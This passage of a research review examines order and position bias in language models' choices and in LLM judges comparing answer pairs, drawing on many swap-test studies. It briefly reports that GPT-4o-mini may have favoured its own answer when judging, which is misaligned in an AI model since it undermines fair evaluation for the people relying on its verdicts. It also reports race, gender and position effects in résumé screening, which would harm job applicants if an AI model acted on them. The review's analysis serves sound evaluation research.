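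Llama 3.1 8B also declared a tie on all 40 trials with duplicate answers that contained text. When both answers were empty, or both contained only spaces, it named a winner in all 80 trials. Those 80 trials repeat only two prompts, so they provide little evidence of how common the failure is, but they show that identical answers don't guarantee a tie.

The ties mostly disappeared when the wording differed. Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same checklist items in different words, and showed each pair in both orders at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B never declared a tie and chose the same slot twice on 58 pairs. Qwen 2.5 14B chose the same slot twice on 32 pairs and the same answer twice on 27. The larger Qwen 2.5 32B declared ties in both orders on 34 pairs, and its winner changed with the order on only five. The pairs come from ten invented tasks, and nobody checked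 independently that the answers were equally good, so some of the consistent choices may be reasonable. Unequal quality would not explain Llama's choices, though, because its winner changed with the order on nearly every pair.

A judge can apparently recognise a repeated text and call it a tie without being good at recognising equal quality. Usami and colleagues found that some models can also recognise when differently written programs are equivalent. They built 96 pairs of programs that were written differently but gave the same output on every input in a fixed range, which they confirmed by running them all. Three newer models, Qwen 3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, declared a tie on all 96 pairs in both orders. The conditions were favourable because the programs were simple and they told the judge to consider correctness and ignore style, length and speed. Most everyday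 comparisons have no such clear definition of "equal".

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models write a résumé that met the requirements of a real job advertisement. They then reworded it without changing the qualifications and gave the two versions different signals of race and gender, such as names or awards. A valid screener should abstain from choosing between them, but the models they tested did not do so reliably. The résumés appeared in random order, and the experiment does not show whether position, the race and gender signals, or the new wording influenced the choices.

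### Arbitrary words

Another way to remove the reasons for a choice is to ask about something that doesn't matter. Alonso (2026), in *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, asked 42 models to choose one of two ordinary words, such as "sweet" or "bitter", and reply with only that word. Alonso gave each model 30 pairs, each ten times in each order, at temperature 0.7.

The models chose the first word 75.8 percent of the time in the original order and 59.3 percent after the swap. The average, 67.5 percent, measures the preference for the first position. The two figures differ because the word that Alonso happened to put first was often the one the models preferred. They chose "sweet" over "bitter" in 91 percent of trials and "fast" over "slow" in 87 percent, with both orders counted equally. Only "triangle" and "oval" were chosen equally often. How common a word is in English explained very little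 of these preferences.

A model may have preferences between options that seem interchangeable to the person asking. In a companion article of the same title, Alonso points out that Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview has strong favourites that it picks in either order, although it looks neutral because it chose the first word 48 percent of the time. By contrast, a model from Liquid AI had almost no favourites and chose the first word 82 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 chose the second word 65 percent of the time.

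The overall result is based on more than 24,000 answers and is probably sound. The figures for single models are less reliable, partly because they appear to mix plain questions with questions that began with a sentence of context. Alonso, who worked alone with the help of AI tools, also let a routing service choose which company's servers ran each open model, and the first-word share for one model varied by up to 8 percentage points between servers. Some of the models reasoned before they answered, so their answers are hard to compare with the single-token choices in the investment study.

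Position mattered much less when a sentence of context gave even a slight reason to prefer one word. Across all the questions with such a sentence, the first word was chosen only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent without one. In one case, a remark about coffee served without milk raised the share of "bitter" from 10 percent to almost 100.

*Failure to Mix* (2025) describes a smaller experiment with 11 pairs of words, in which the prompt specified how often the model should give each word. The models gave one marked word in each pair 75.5 percent of the time when it was first and 62.6 percent when it was second. They therefore chose the first word about 56 percent of the time, a weaker bias than in Alonso's data. The bias disappeared when the prompt asked for an uneven split. When the target for the marked word was 49 percent, the models never gave it, even when it came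 first.

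## Whether order only breaks ties or also overrides preferences

Position affects a model's choice most when two options are equally good, and two accounts could explain this. Under pure tie-breaking, the model ranks the options and uses their order only if the best ones tie. Under the additive account, the model always favors a certain position, and this bias decides the choice whenever it is stronger than the preference between the options. Both accounts predict that swapping the order will change which option the model picks if the options are equally good, but not if one is far better. If one is only slightly better, tie-breaking predicts that the model will always pick it, while the additive account predicts that position will often override the preference.

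### A theory of tie-breaking

In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) work out what must hold for order to only break ties. They consider a person who chooses exactly one option from every list and whose choice may depend on the order. They impose one condition, called partition independence. If she chooses from each part of a list split in two, and then between the two winners in their original order, she must end up with the option she would have chosen from the whole list. This is equivalent to a simpler requirement that removing an option she did not choose never changes her choice.

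Rubinstein and Salant prove that a person meets this condition exactly when she ranks all the options, with ties allowed, and takes the best one on the list. If several tie for best, she takes the first or the last of them. This choice is fixed for each group of tied options but can differ between groups. For example, she might hire the first of two equally excellent candidates but the last of two equally poor ones.

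The proof effectively uses a swap test. She prefers an option if she picks it in both orders, and the options tie if she picks the same slot both times. If $x$ ties with $y$ and $y$ ties with $z$, then $x$ must also tie with $z$, and she must pick the same slot in all three comparisons.

Many developers treat reversals as ties in this way. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a system in which a judge model compares candidate solutions in pairs, with each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the system picks the winner at random, which does no harm if a reversal really means a tie.

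### Position as a bonus

The additive model breaks partition independence. Suppose a language model scores three options, in the order listed, at 5.0, 5.15 and 5.3, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. Given the whole list, it chooses the best option, because 5.3 beats 5.2. If it first chooses between only the second and third options, the 5.15 option comes first, rises to 5.35 and wins. When the language model then compares the 5.0 option with that winner, in that order, the 5.0 option rises to 5.2 and beats 5.15, so the worst of the three is chosen.

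Swap tests on the same options would also reveal the bonus. Swapping the order reverses the choice between the middle option and each of the other two, because the gaps of 0.15 are smaller than the bonus. But the best option beats the worst in both orders, because their gap of 0.3 is larger. If order only broke ties, the middle option would have to be tied with both of the others, so those two would also be tied and the choice between them would reverse too. An experimenter who found this pattern could therefore rule out pure tie-breaking without seeing any scores.

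### Résumés and wall colours

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) made the most direct attempt to separate the two accounts. They tested three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's Llama 3 8B. In one task, the model chose the better of two colours for a child's room. In the other, it played a hiring manager and chose the stronger of two candidates for a job, such as nurse or mechanical engineer.

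Yin and colleagues sorted the colours and résumés into four quality tiers and confirmed that options from a higher tier usually beat options from the tier below. They then picked pairs from within each tier where neither option won consistently. Position had a good chance of affecting the choice in these pairs, so the results cannot show how often order decides ordinary choices.

In the colour task at temperature zero, the models chose the same slot at least 98 percent of the time, but which slot depended on the tier. The same pattern appears at temperature 1. The table shows the share of choices at that temperature that went to the first-listed option. The row for Claude 4 Sonnet comes from a later check on a larger model.

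| Model and task | Highest tier | Second tier | Third tier | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

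Every model favoured the first option in the highest tier and the second option in the lowest. They differed in where the switch came.

### Using temperature to find a hidden preference

When a model chooses the option in the same position in both orders, the options may be tied, or the model may have a preference that position overrides. Yin and colleagues distinguish these cases by raising the temperature.

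Their example has two options worth 5 and 5.1 to the model, and a boost of 0.2 for the first slot. At temperature zero, the first option always wins, by 5.2 to 5.1 in one order and by 5.3 to 5.0 in the other. At temperature 1, each value also gets random noise of up to 0.4. The noise can overturn a lead of 0.1 more easily than a lead of 0.3, so the better option wins more than half the time across the two orders.

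Suppose the noise is independent for each option and evenly spread between 0 and 0.4. The better option then wins 97 percent of the time when it comes first and 28 percent when it comes second, for an average of 62.5 percent. If the two options were worth the same, each would win 50 percent on that average.

Yin and colleagues ran 600 comparisons for each pair at temperature 1 and found a statistically significant preference in eight of the twelve colour pairs and five of the twelve résumé pairs. Position had hidden these preferences at temperature 0. They conclude that order distorts preferences as well as breaking ties.

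In the eight colour pairs, the favoured colour won only 54 to 65 percent of the comparisons. But these shares average over both orders, which understates a preference when position strongly affects the choice.

When Claude 3 Haiku chose between two off-whites, Pale Linen and Oyster, order affected its choices more than its preference for Pale Linen did. It chose Pale Linen in 64 percent of comparisons and whichever colour came second in 80 percent. These figures imply that it chose Pale Linen about 34 percent of the time when it came first and 94 percent when it came second. In log-odds, that is a preference of about 1.0 for Pale Linen and a pull of about 1.7 towards the second slot. The estimate is rough because the slot figure rests on only 100 comparisons. Without the positional pull, the model would have chosen Pale Linen about 74 percent of the time. At temperature zero, it would choose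 Oyster whenever Pale Linen came first, despite preferring Pale Linen.

### What "indifferent" means in this test

The four colour pairs without a significant preference are weaker evidence for ties than they seem. GPT-4o-mini chose Aqua Mist over Soft Sky Blue by 53 to 47 percent, which Yin and colleagues count as no clear preference. Their test treats the 600 answers as coin tosses, but the model chose the first slot 98 percent of the time. If it had always done so, each colour would have won exactly 300 times, so only choices of the second slot can make the split uneven.

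To reach 53 percent, Aqua Mist must be chosen from the second slot at least 15 times. At a rate of 2 percent, the model would choose the second slot only about 12 times in 600 comparisons. So nearly all the second-slot choices must have gone to Aqua Mist, which would be unlikely if the colours tied. The count of eight hidden preferences in twelve is probably too low.

The résumé results have a similar problem. In half of the combinations of model and tier, one slot received at least 97 percent of the choices even at temperature 1, which leaves almost no exceptions to examine. The temperature test is least able to detect a preference when the positional pull is strongest relative to it. For example, with a preference of 1.0 in log-odds and a positional pull of 4.0, the preferred option would win just 52 percent of the time across both orders at temperature 1, compared with 73 percent if there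 were no positional pull. That is below the roughly 54 percent needed to detect a preference in 600 comparisons. Doubling the temperature would raise the share to 55 percent, but raising it much further would make the choices too random for the preference to be detected.

Another part of the study used temperature zero, so its results don't depend on sampling. The three models slightly favoured women when they compared a man with a woman. GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8 percent of the time. If order only broke ties, this preference should have decided those choices whichever candidate came first. But GPT-4o-mini chose its favoured slot in 92.8 percent of the mixed-gender pairs, hardly less than the 93.6 percent for same-gender pairs. The share fell further for Llama 3 8B, from 89.2 to 72.3 percent. Nearly all the candidates who won from the weaker slot were women, as one would expect if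 a small gender preference and a larger position bias add together.

An option the model ranks lower is not always worse. Claude 3 Haiku picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64 percent of 128 direct comparisons, but an employer loses nothing when position overrides that preference. The temperature test measures the effect of everything that stays with an option when its position changes, including its name. Yin and colleagues reduced this problem by using two names that the models rated about equally.

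### Why the direction changes with quality

The switch from the first slot to the second initially seems to support tie-breaking. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of satisficing, a rule from the economist Herbert Simon in which a person takes the first option on a list that is good enough, or the last option if none is. This produces primacy among good options and recency among poor ones, as in the table.

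But satisficing treats all good options as ties and all poor ones as ties, so it can't account for the hidden preferences that Yin and colleagues found within tiers.

Choices among three options are even harder to reconcile with tie-breaking. Yin and colleagues showed each set of three in all six orders, and GPT-4o-mini chose the middle option 83 percent of the time for third-tier colours and 92 percent for third-tier résumés. A chooser who obeys partition independence can take the middle option in at most two of the six orders, or 33 percent, because a single best option is in the middle only twice and a tie goes to the first or last of the tied options.

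Yin and colleagues suggest that the models compare each option with an implicit standard learned in training, which helps the first option if it is above the standard and hurts it if it is below. A simple version would count the first option's distance from the standard $r$ slightly more, by a factor of $1 + k$. For two options with values $v_x$ and $v_y$, the positional term is then

$$b = k\left(\frac{v_x + v_y}{2} - r\right)$$

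It is positive when the two options are on average better than the standard and negative when they are worse. This fits the results for pairs, but Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how the idea would explain a preference for the middle of three options.

They also describe the pull towards the middle as new in both people and machines, but Rubinstein and Salant's survey of human experiments cites a 1995 study by Nicholas Christenfeld in which people tended to choose from the middle of a grocery shelf. The same survey describes experiments by David Houston and colleagues in which people saw two options one after the other. They favoured the second when the options shared bad features and had different good ones, and the first when the options shared good features and had different bad ones. This reversal is at least close to the switch between tiers.

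The direction of the bias can also change with the question when researchers haven't deliberately varied quality. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested one model, JEV, on pairs from two political science studies. The winner changed with the order in 8.8 percent of pairs in the first study and 8.5 percent in the second. JEV favoured the second slot by about 3.6 percentage points in the first study, but on average favoured neither slot by much in the second. Repeating identical requests changed the winner only 1.4 percent of the time, so random variation explains few of the reversals. In the second study, JEV probably favoured the first slot in some pairs and the second slot in others.

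A single constant $b$ therefore cannot describe these models, even if adding a positional term to a preference is broadly right.

### What a better slot is worth

The colour and résumé tests don't show whether position can outweigh anything a person cares about, which is easier to judge with prices. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had models shop on a mock website with eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, then estimated how much each feature affected the choice.

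With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller could charge roughly twice as much for a product in the top row as in the bottom row and keep the same chance of a sale. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could charge about 17 percent more. It is hard to call this tie-breaking when the price difference can be so large. The layout of the page alone did not cause the effect, since order still mattered when the models received the products as a plain text list. Telling the models to ignore position did not help much.

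The estimate assumes that position and price always trade off at the same rate, but another experiment in the study contradicts this. Allouah and colleagues showed the models eight products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper product only about 9 percent of the time. Under the estimated weights, even a 10 percent discount would have raised the chance that the model chose that product only from 12.5 percent to about 15 percent. The model gave price far more weight when it was the only difference than when the model also had to consider brands, ratings and reviews.

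Older models did worse. With a discount of 1 percent, GPT-4o failed to choose the cheaper product more than 25 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 more than 63 percent. Larger discounts made these errors much rarer. The experiment does not show how many of the errors came from position, because a model can also overlook a small price difference in a screenshot.

These results help explain why Buchanan and Foster saw no reversals when one investment had both a higher return and lower risk, but did see them when return and risk conflicted. They argue that a model's ranking stays fairly stable while the strength of its preferences shifts, so the instability appears only when the model is nearly indifferent. This is the additive account, and it is right that a large enough preference hides the effect of position. But the shopping experiment suggests that the kind of comparison also matters.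 A small advantage can settle the choice if nothing counts against it, but position can override a much larger one if the model has to weigh it against something else.

The additive account fits better than pure tie-breaking, provided that the positional term can change in size and direction with the question. Pure tie-breaking cannot explain the hidden preferences, the mixed-gender pairs or the choices from the middle.

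### Sooner and later rewards

A choice that should be easy can also be close for the model. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to choose between an investment that paid $20,000 in six months and one that paid $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also gave a time horizon, the date by which the result had to count. With a horizon of one, two or five years, the $20,000 investment is the right choice because only it pays out in time.

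They put 960 such questions to each model and measured order stability, the share of pairs on which the model chose the same investment in both orders. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, it collapsed on the horizons between the two payment dates:

| Time horizon | Order stability | Chose the ten-year investment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 0% |
| 1 year | 6% | 47% |
| 2 years | 0% | 50% |
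| 5 years | 6% | 53% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% |

For horizons of one to five years, the model almost always took whichever investment came first, though the right-hand column alone could make it look unsure. Raising the later payment from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.

The additive model can explain this naturally without assuming that the positional pull grew. The preference favours the sooner payment at six months and the later one at ten years, so it must pass through zero somewhere in between, and near that point even a modest positional pull decides the answer. But so few answers went against the favoured slot that the data do not show whether the language model had a small preference that position overrode or no preference at all.

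Whether order broke a tie or overrode a preference hardly matters to the person asking, because about half of the answers recommended an investment that would pay out years too late. Tie-breaking is harmless only if the options are equally good for that person. If the options were tied for the model here, it was because the model failed to work out which one met the deadline.

Stable answers were not necessarily good either. The related model Qwen3-4B gave the same answer in both orders on 83 percent of pairs with a five-year horizon, but it chose the ten-year investment 92 percent of the time.

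Larger models did much better on these questions. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the right investment every time on horizons of one to five years, and GPT-5.4 did so at least 97 percent of the time. But with a horizon of 50 years, when both investments would pay out in time, GPT-5.4's choice changed with the order on 27 percent of pairs.

Some recent models also followed position when the question gave no horizon and so had no right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later payment 100 percent of the time when it came second and 23 percent when it came first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 94 and 17 percent. Averaged over both orders, Haiku chose the later payment 62 percent of the time and Sonnet 55 percent. Those averages alone would look like a mild willingness to wait.

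## Order effects in models that judge pairs of answers

The earliest swap tests, which show a judge model the same pair of answers in both orders, used answers that were almost equally good. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested judges on two GPT-3.5 answers to each of the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench, a benchmark covering writing, mathematics, coding and other subjects. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65 percent of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46 percent and Claude v1 on 24 percent. When the verdict changed, the judge nearly always favoured whichever answer came first.

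Zheng and colleagues then renamed the two assistants in the prompt to test whether the judges favoured a position or a name. GPT-4's results barely changed, which points to position bias. Claude v1's consistency rose sharply, to 56 percent, and most of its remaining inconsistent judgments favoured the second answer. Much of its apparent position bias had therefore been a bias towards the name "Assistant A". Adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5 percent, but Zheng and colleagues warned that a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

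### Fifteen judges on ordinary comparisons

Even people sometimes could not tell the answers in that test apart. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used more ordinary comparisons. Its 15 judges compared pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions, one from one of about 30 models and the other always from Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot. They had to name a winner in each pair. They also judged work from DevBench, a software development benchmark, where they could declare a tie.

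In the table below, consistency is the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders. The lean runs from −1, if the judge always picks the answer shown first, to +1, if it always picks the answer shown second.

| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench lean | DevBench consistency | DevBench lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | +0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | +0.01 | 76% | +0.22 |
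| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | −0.05 | 89% | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | −0.12 | 80% | −0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | +0.23 | 84% | +0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | +0.18 | 23% | +0.75 |

Shi and colleagues also sent some identical prompts three times, at temperature 1, and recorded how often the most common verdict appeared. These results can be used to estimate how much of the inconsistency is random. If a judge gives one of two verdicts with probability $p$, the expected share of the most common verdict over three runs is $1 - p(1-p)$. The reversal rate from noise alone, $2p(1-p)$, is twice the difference between that share and 1.

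When GPT-4 judged the same MT-Bench pairs repeatedly in the same order, it gave its most common verdict 97 percent of the time. Noise should therefore reverse about 6 percent of its verdicts, but 18 percent changed when the answers were swapped. For Claude 3 Haiku, noise should reverse about 22 percent, but 43 percent changed. GPT-4o was almost perfectly consistent when the order stayed the same, yet it changed its verdict on 24 percent of swapped pairs. Shi and colleagues are right that random variation does not explain the bias of capable judges, though it accounts for part of the inconsistency.

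Their best-known finding is that judges become more consistent as the gap in quality between the answers grows. But they measured that gap with the judge's own verdicts. Let $w$ be the share of pairs that a model wins in both orders and $l$ the share that it loses in both. Reversed pairs count as half a win, so without ties,

$$\text{win rate} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{w-l}{2}, \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{|w-l|}{2}, \qquad \text{consistency} = w + l$$

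The gap cannot exceed half the consistency. A gap of 0.4 requires a consistency of at least 80 percent, and a judge that reverses on every pair produces a gap of zero between any two models. High consistency at large gaps is therefore partly a result of the arithmetic. A small gap does not require low consistency, because two models could each clearly win half the questions, with $w$ and $l$ both at 50 percent. The low consistency found at small gaps is therefore informative, but a proper test needs a measure of closeness that does not come from the judge.

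### Measuring closeness independently

Comparing the two studies of MT-Bench gives a rough test of this kind. GPT-4 was consistent on 65 percent of pairs when GPT-3.5 had written both answers, and on 82 percent when one answer came from Vicuna and the other from one of various other models. Both studies used the same questions, but their prompts differed, and the version of GPT-4 may have differed too.

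Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied how close answers were in quality in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Thirteen judges compared every pair in both orders and could declare ties.

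On average, the judges changed their verdict on 15 percent of the easy pairs and 41 percent of the hard ones, and every judge did worse on the hard set. The rate rose from 7 to 25 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 14 to 44 percent for GPT-5-Chat. (According to the abstract, the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, fail on nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but that figure fits only Gemini.) The effect does not seem to depend on Gemini's writing style. When Feng and colleagues replaced the hard answers with answers from a Qwen model, the one judge they retested changed its verdict at almost the same rate.

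Feng and colleagues also tested people on a sample of 50 questions. They gave the two orders of each pair to different people, whose verdicts conflicted on 15 percent of easy pairs and 33 percent of hard ones. These figures measure disagreement between people, not how often one person would change their verdict if the answers were swapped.

SAGE shows that inconsistency is concentrated in close pairs, but not how much of it comes from position. Random noise also changes more verdicts when answers are close, and SAGE's measure counts both full reversals and wins that become ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) shows the effect of position more clearly because it reports which slot won. The study used 200 school texts from the CLEAR collection, which teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays from ASAP 2.0, which human raters had scored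 from 1 to 6. These rankings and scores determine which pairs are close.

All six judges, on both collections, were less consistent on the quarter of pairs that people rated closest than on the quarter they rated furthest apart. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict when the order was swapped on 66 percent of the closest pairs of school texts and 96 percent of the furthest apart. In 97 percent of the cases where its verdict on the school texts changed, it had chosen whichever text came first both times, a split far too uneven to be random noise.

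Two answers can also seem close in quality only because the judge lacks information. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) gave five models 7,609 Italian questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One version included a passage containing the answer, another kept the same two answers but omitted the passage, and a third offered two irrelevant answers. Position bias was almost absent with the passage and rose steeply as the choice became more uncertain. Removing the passage does not make the wrong answer any better, so the bias depends on how far apart in quality the options seem to the model.

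The same pattern appears when models follow instructions instead of judging answers. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models two contradictory descriptions of a mathematical function and asked a question whose answer showed which one they had followed. The descriptions came in four formats: formulas, sentences containing formulas, plain words, and examples of inputs and outputs.

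Models favoured formulas and sentences containing formulas about equally. When the two were compared directly, formulas won 60 percent of the time, and the description listed second won 68 percent. In the other five pairings, the preferred format won between 78 and 93 percent of the time, and the description listed second won only 51 to 55 percent.

The additive model explains most of this drop with a constant positional pull. A pull of about 0.8 in log-odds towards the second description accounts for the 68 percent. The same pull would give it 54 to 62 percent in the other pairings, somewhat more than Wang and colleagues observed. The calculation is rough because it treats all models and questions alike.

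### Ties that do not add up

Brocai and Becker also provide data on whether order only breaks ties. They treat two texts as tied when the judge's choice changes with the order. Under Rubinstein and Salant's theory, if order only breaks ties, two texts that both tie with a third must also tie with each other.

All six judges broke this rule. In 4 to 29 percent of groups of three texts, two of the pairs were tied but the judge consistently preferred one text in the remaining pair. The additive model predicts this pattern. Some of these cases could be noise, especially for GPT-5.4-nano, whose changed verdicts on the school texts were split 61 to 39 between the slots. Noise cannot explain the result for Google's Gemma 3 4B, because nearly all its changed verdicts favoured the first slot. Gemma also had the most groups of this kind, 27 percent on the school texts and 29 percent on the essays.

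### Why recent figures disagree

Some reports from 2026 suggest that position bias has almost disappeared from the best judges. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges rated each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could declare a tie on each criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same slot in both orders on only 3.3 percent of these decisions, and Claude Sonnet 4 on 5.5 percent. Lukassen and colleagues also report low figures for 2026 judges.

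Other reports from the same year find a large effect. Lech Mazur, posting as @LechMazur (2026), announced a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The median model changed its choice on 45 percent of the pairs with decisive verdicts, and GPT-5.4 on 66 percent. If "decisive" means the judge named a winner both times, noise alone could reverse at most half of these verdicts, so it could explain the median figure but not GPT-5.4's.

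The models' age does not explain the difference. GPT-5.4 is newer than all the judges in *PRIMEAPE*, which date from 2025 or earlier.

Part of the difference comes from how similar the answers are. Lightly edited copies of one story are probably about as close as two different texts can be, whereas the answers in *PRIMEAPE* come from five different models. Three judges appear in both SAGE and *PRIMEAPE*, so the two can be compared on the same models. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed after the swap, including changes between a win and a tie.

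| Judge | SAGE, easy pairs | *PRIMEAPE* | SAGE, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 13% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 33% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 56% | 57% |

Each judge changes its verdict at least twice as often on SAGE's hard pairs as on its easy ones, so the same model can look reliable or unreliable depending on which pairs a study uses. The middle column is harder to interpret because *PRIMEAPE* also uses different prompts and more languages.

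The table also shows that Gemini's 3.3 percent on *PRIMEAPE* measures only part of its sensitivity to order. Its verdict changed on 13 percent of decisions, mostly from a win to a tie or from a tie to a win. A third measure, the average lean towards the first slot, can be lower still because opposite leans cancel out. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a lean of −0.01 on a scale from −1 to +1, but it chose the same slot in both orders on 11 percent of decisions and changed its verdict on 32 percent.

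How a study treats ties can greatly change the reversal rate it reports. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of similar answers in both orders and declares 90 of them tied each time. For six of the other ten pairs, it picks a different winner when the order is swapped, and for four it picks the same one. The reversal rate is 6 percent if the study counts all pairs and 60 percent if it excludes the ties.

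This matters for *PRIMEAPE* because people called slightly more than half of the comparisons ties, averaged over the five criteria. On safety they did so 95 percent of the time, usually because neither answer was harmful. A judge that recognises two harmless answers as equally safe can give the same verdict in both orders, however strong its position bias would be in a forced choice. The low rates therefore partly reflect the better judges' ability to recognise ties, and do not mean that one answer was always much better than the other.

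Order effects also vary widely between judges. On the same *PRIMEAPE* pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same slot in both orders on 3 percent of decisions, while Qwen2.5-7B did so on 49 percent, nearly always choosing the first. The effects also vary with the subject of the question. On SAGE's hard pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict on 21 percent of mathematics comparisons but on 59 percent of those about following precise instructions. One possible reason is that mathematical answers by the same model can still differ in whether they are correct.

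Asking for an explanation is unlikely to account for the low figures, because Mikhailov and colleagues asked only for verdicts in their position test, although Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 can still reason before giving a visible answer. The effect of wording is less clear. Feng and colleagues found that different prompts had little effect on one small Qwen judge, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that two prompts with the same meaning produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases. None of these studies tested the same judges on both easy and close pairs, with and without a tie option, so they cannot show how much of the disagreement each factor explains.

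### A result that could mean opposite things

*The Coin Flip Judge?* also reports results that seem to show strong position bias on close pairs. Yagubyan had two judges compare answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. The answers were similar in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Answer A, which the paper describes as shown first, won most trials on 72 percent of questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 59 percent with GPT-4.1-mini. Only the GPT-4o-mini result is statistically significant.

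But the paper also says that the order was random in every trial, and it uses "Response A" for GPT-4o-mini's answer. If A means that answer, 72 percent is how often GPT-4o-mini favoured its own work. Yagubyan acknowledges this possibility.

The repeated trials at temperature zero do not help to decide how large position bias is on close pairs. GPT-4o-mini departed from its most common verdict on each question in only 2.8 percent of trials. If A refers to an answer, order hardly mattered, since a judge that always chose the same slot would have switched answers in about half the trials. If A refers to a slot, the judge almost always chose the same slot, whichever answer was in it. If the order was fixed after all, the trials did not test the effect of position.

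### The favoured slot differs between models and tasks

In *PRIMEAPE*, seven of the 12 judges, including all the smallest ones, clearly favoured the answer in the first slot. GPT-5 slightly favoured the second, choosing the second slot in both orders on 6.1 percent of decisions and the first slot in both orders on 1.0 percent. The judges' average preference for the first slot was stronger in English, Norwegian and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that the sets of questions and answers differ between languages, so language may not be the cause.

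The direction of the bias can also change within one model. For the pairs in Brocai and Becker's data where the judge's choice changed with the order, the next table gives the share in which the judge chose whichever answer came first.

| Judge | School texts | Student essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 89% | 2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 89% | 2% |
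| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 86% |

Four of the six judges switched from favoring the first slot to favoring the second. Measuring GPT-5.4-mini's bias on the school texts and subtracting it from the verdicts on the essays would increase the bias.

Yin and colleagues found that models favour the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. This might explain the switch if the judges regard the student essays as weaker than the school texts. Brocai and Becker did not test this, and the judges also assessed different qualities in the two tasks.

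On SAGE's hard pairs, a panel of three strong judges changed its verdict 24.5 percent of the time, only slightly less often than its best member alone (25.0 percent). Models lean in different directions, so a panel might be expected to cancel out most of the bias, but these three judges may have leaned the same way on many pairs. Feng and colleagues do not report the direction of the changes.

### Whether inconsistency on close pairs harms a ranking

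Brocai and Becker argue that changed verdicts on close pairs matter little when the aim is to rank many texts. In the Bradley–Terry model, a verdict counts as evidence in proportion to the gap between the two scores. If the gap is 0.1 in log-odds, the better text should win with odds of only about 1.1 to 1, so a loss is unsurprising. With a gap of 3, the odds are about 20 to 1, and a loss strongly suggests the judge made a mistake. A measure that counts every inconsistent pair equally gives too much weight to the pairs that affect the ranking least.

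In simulations, judges all agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60 percent of pairs but erred on different pairs. The rankings became much less accurate as the errors moved from close pairs to distant ones.

With the six real judges, Brocai and Becker compared each judge's consistency with how well its ranking matched the human one. The correlation was 0.90 for consistency on the most distant pairs, but only 0.25 and not statistically significant for the closest pairs. These results rest on only 12 data points, two from each judge, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship on close pairs.

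In their tests, Gemma 3 4B chose the same school text in both orders on only 22 percent of pairs, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet its ranking matched the teachers' almost as well, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.69. A judge that follows position most of the time can still produce a usable ranking if its other verdicts are good and each text is compared enough times.

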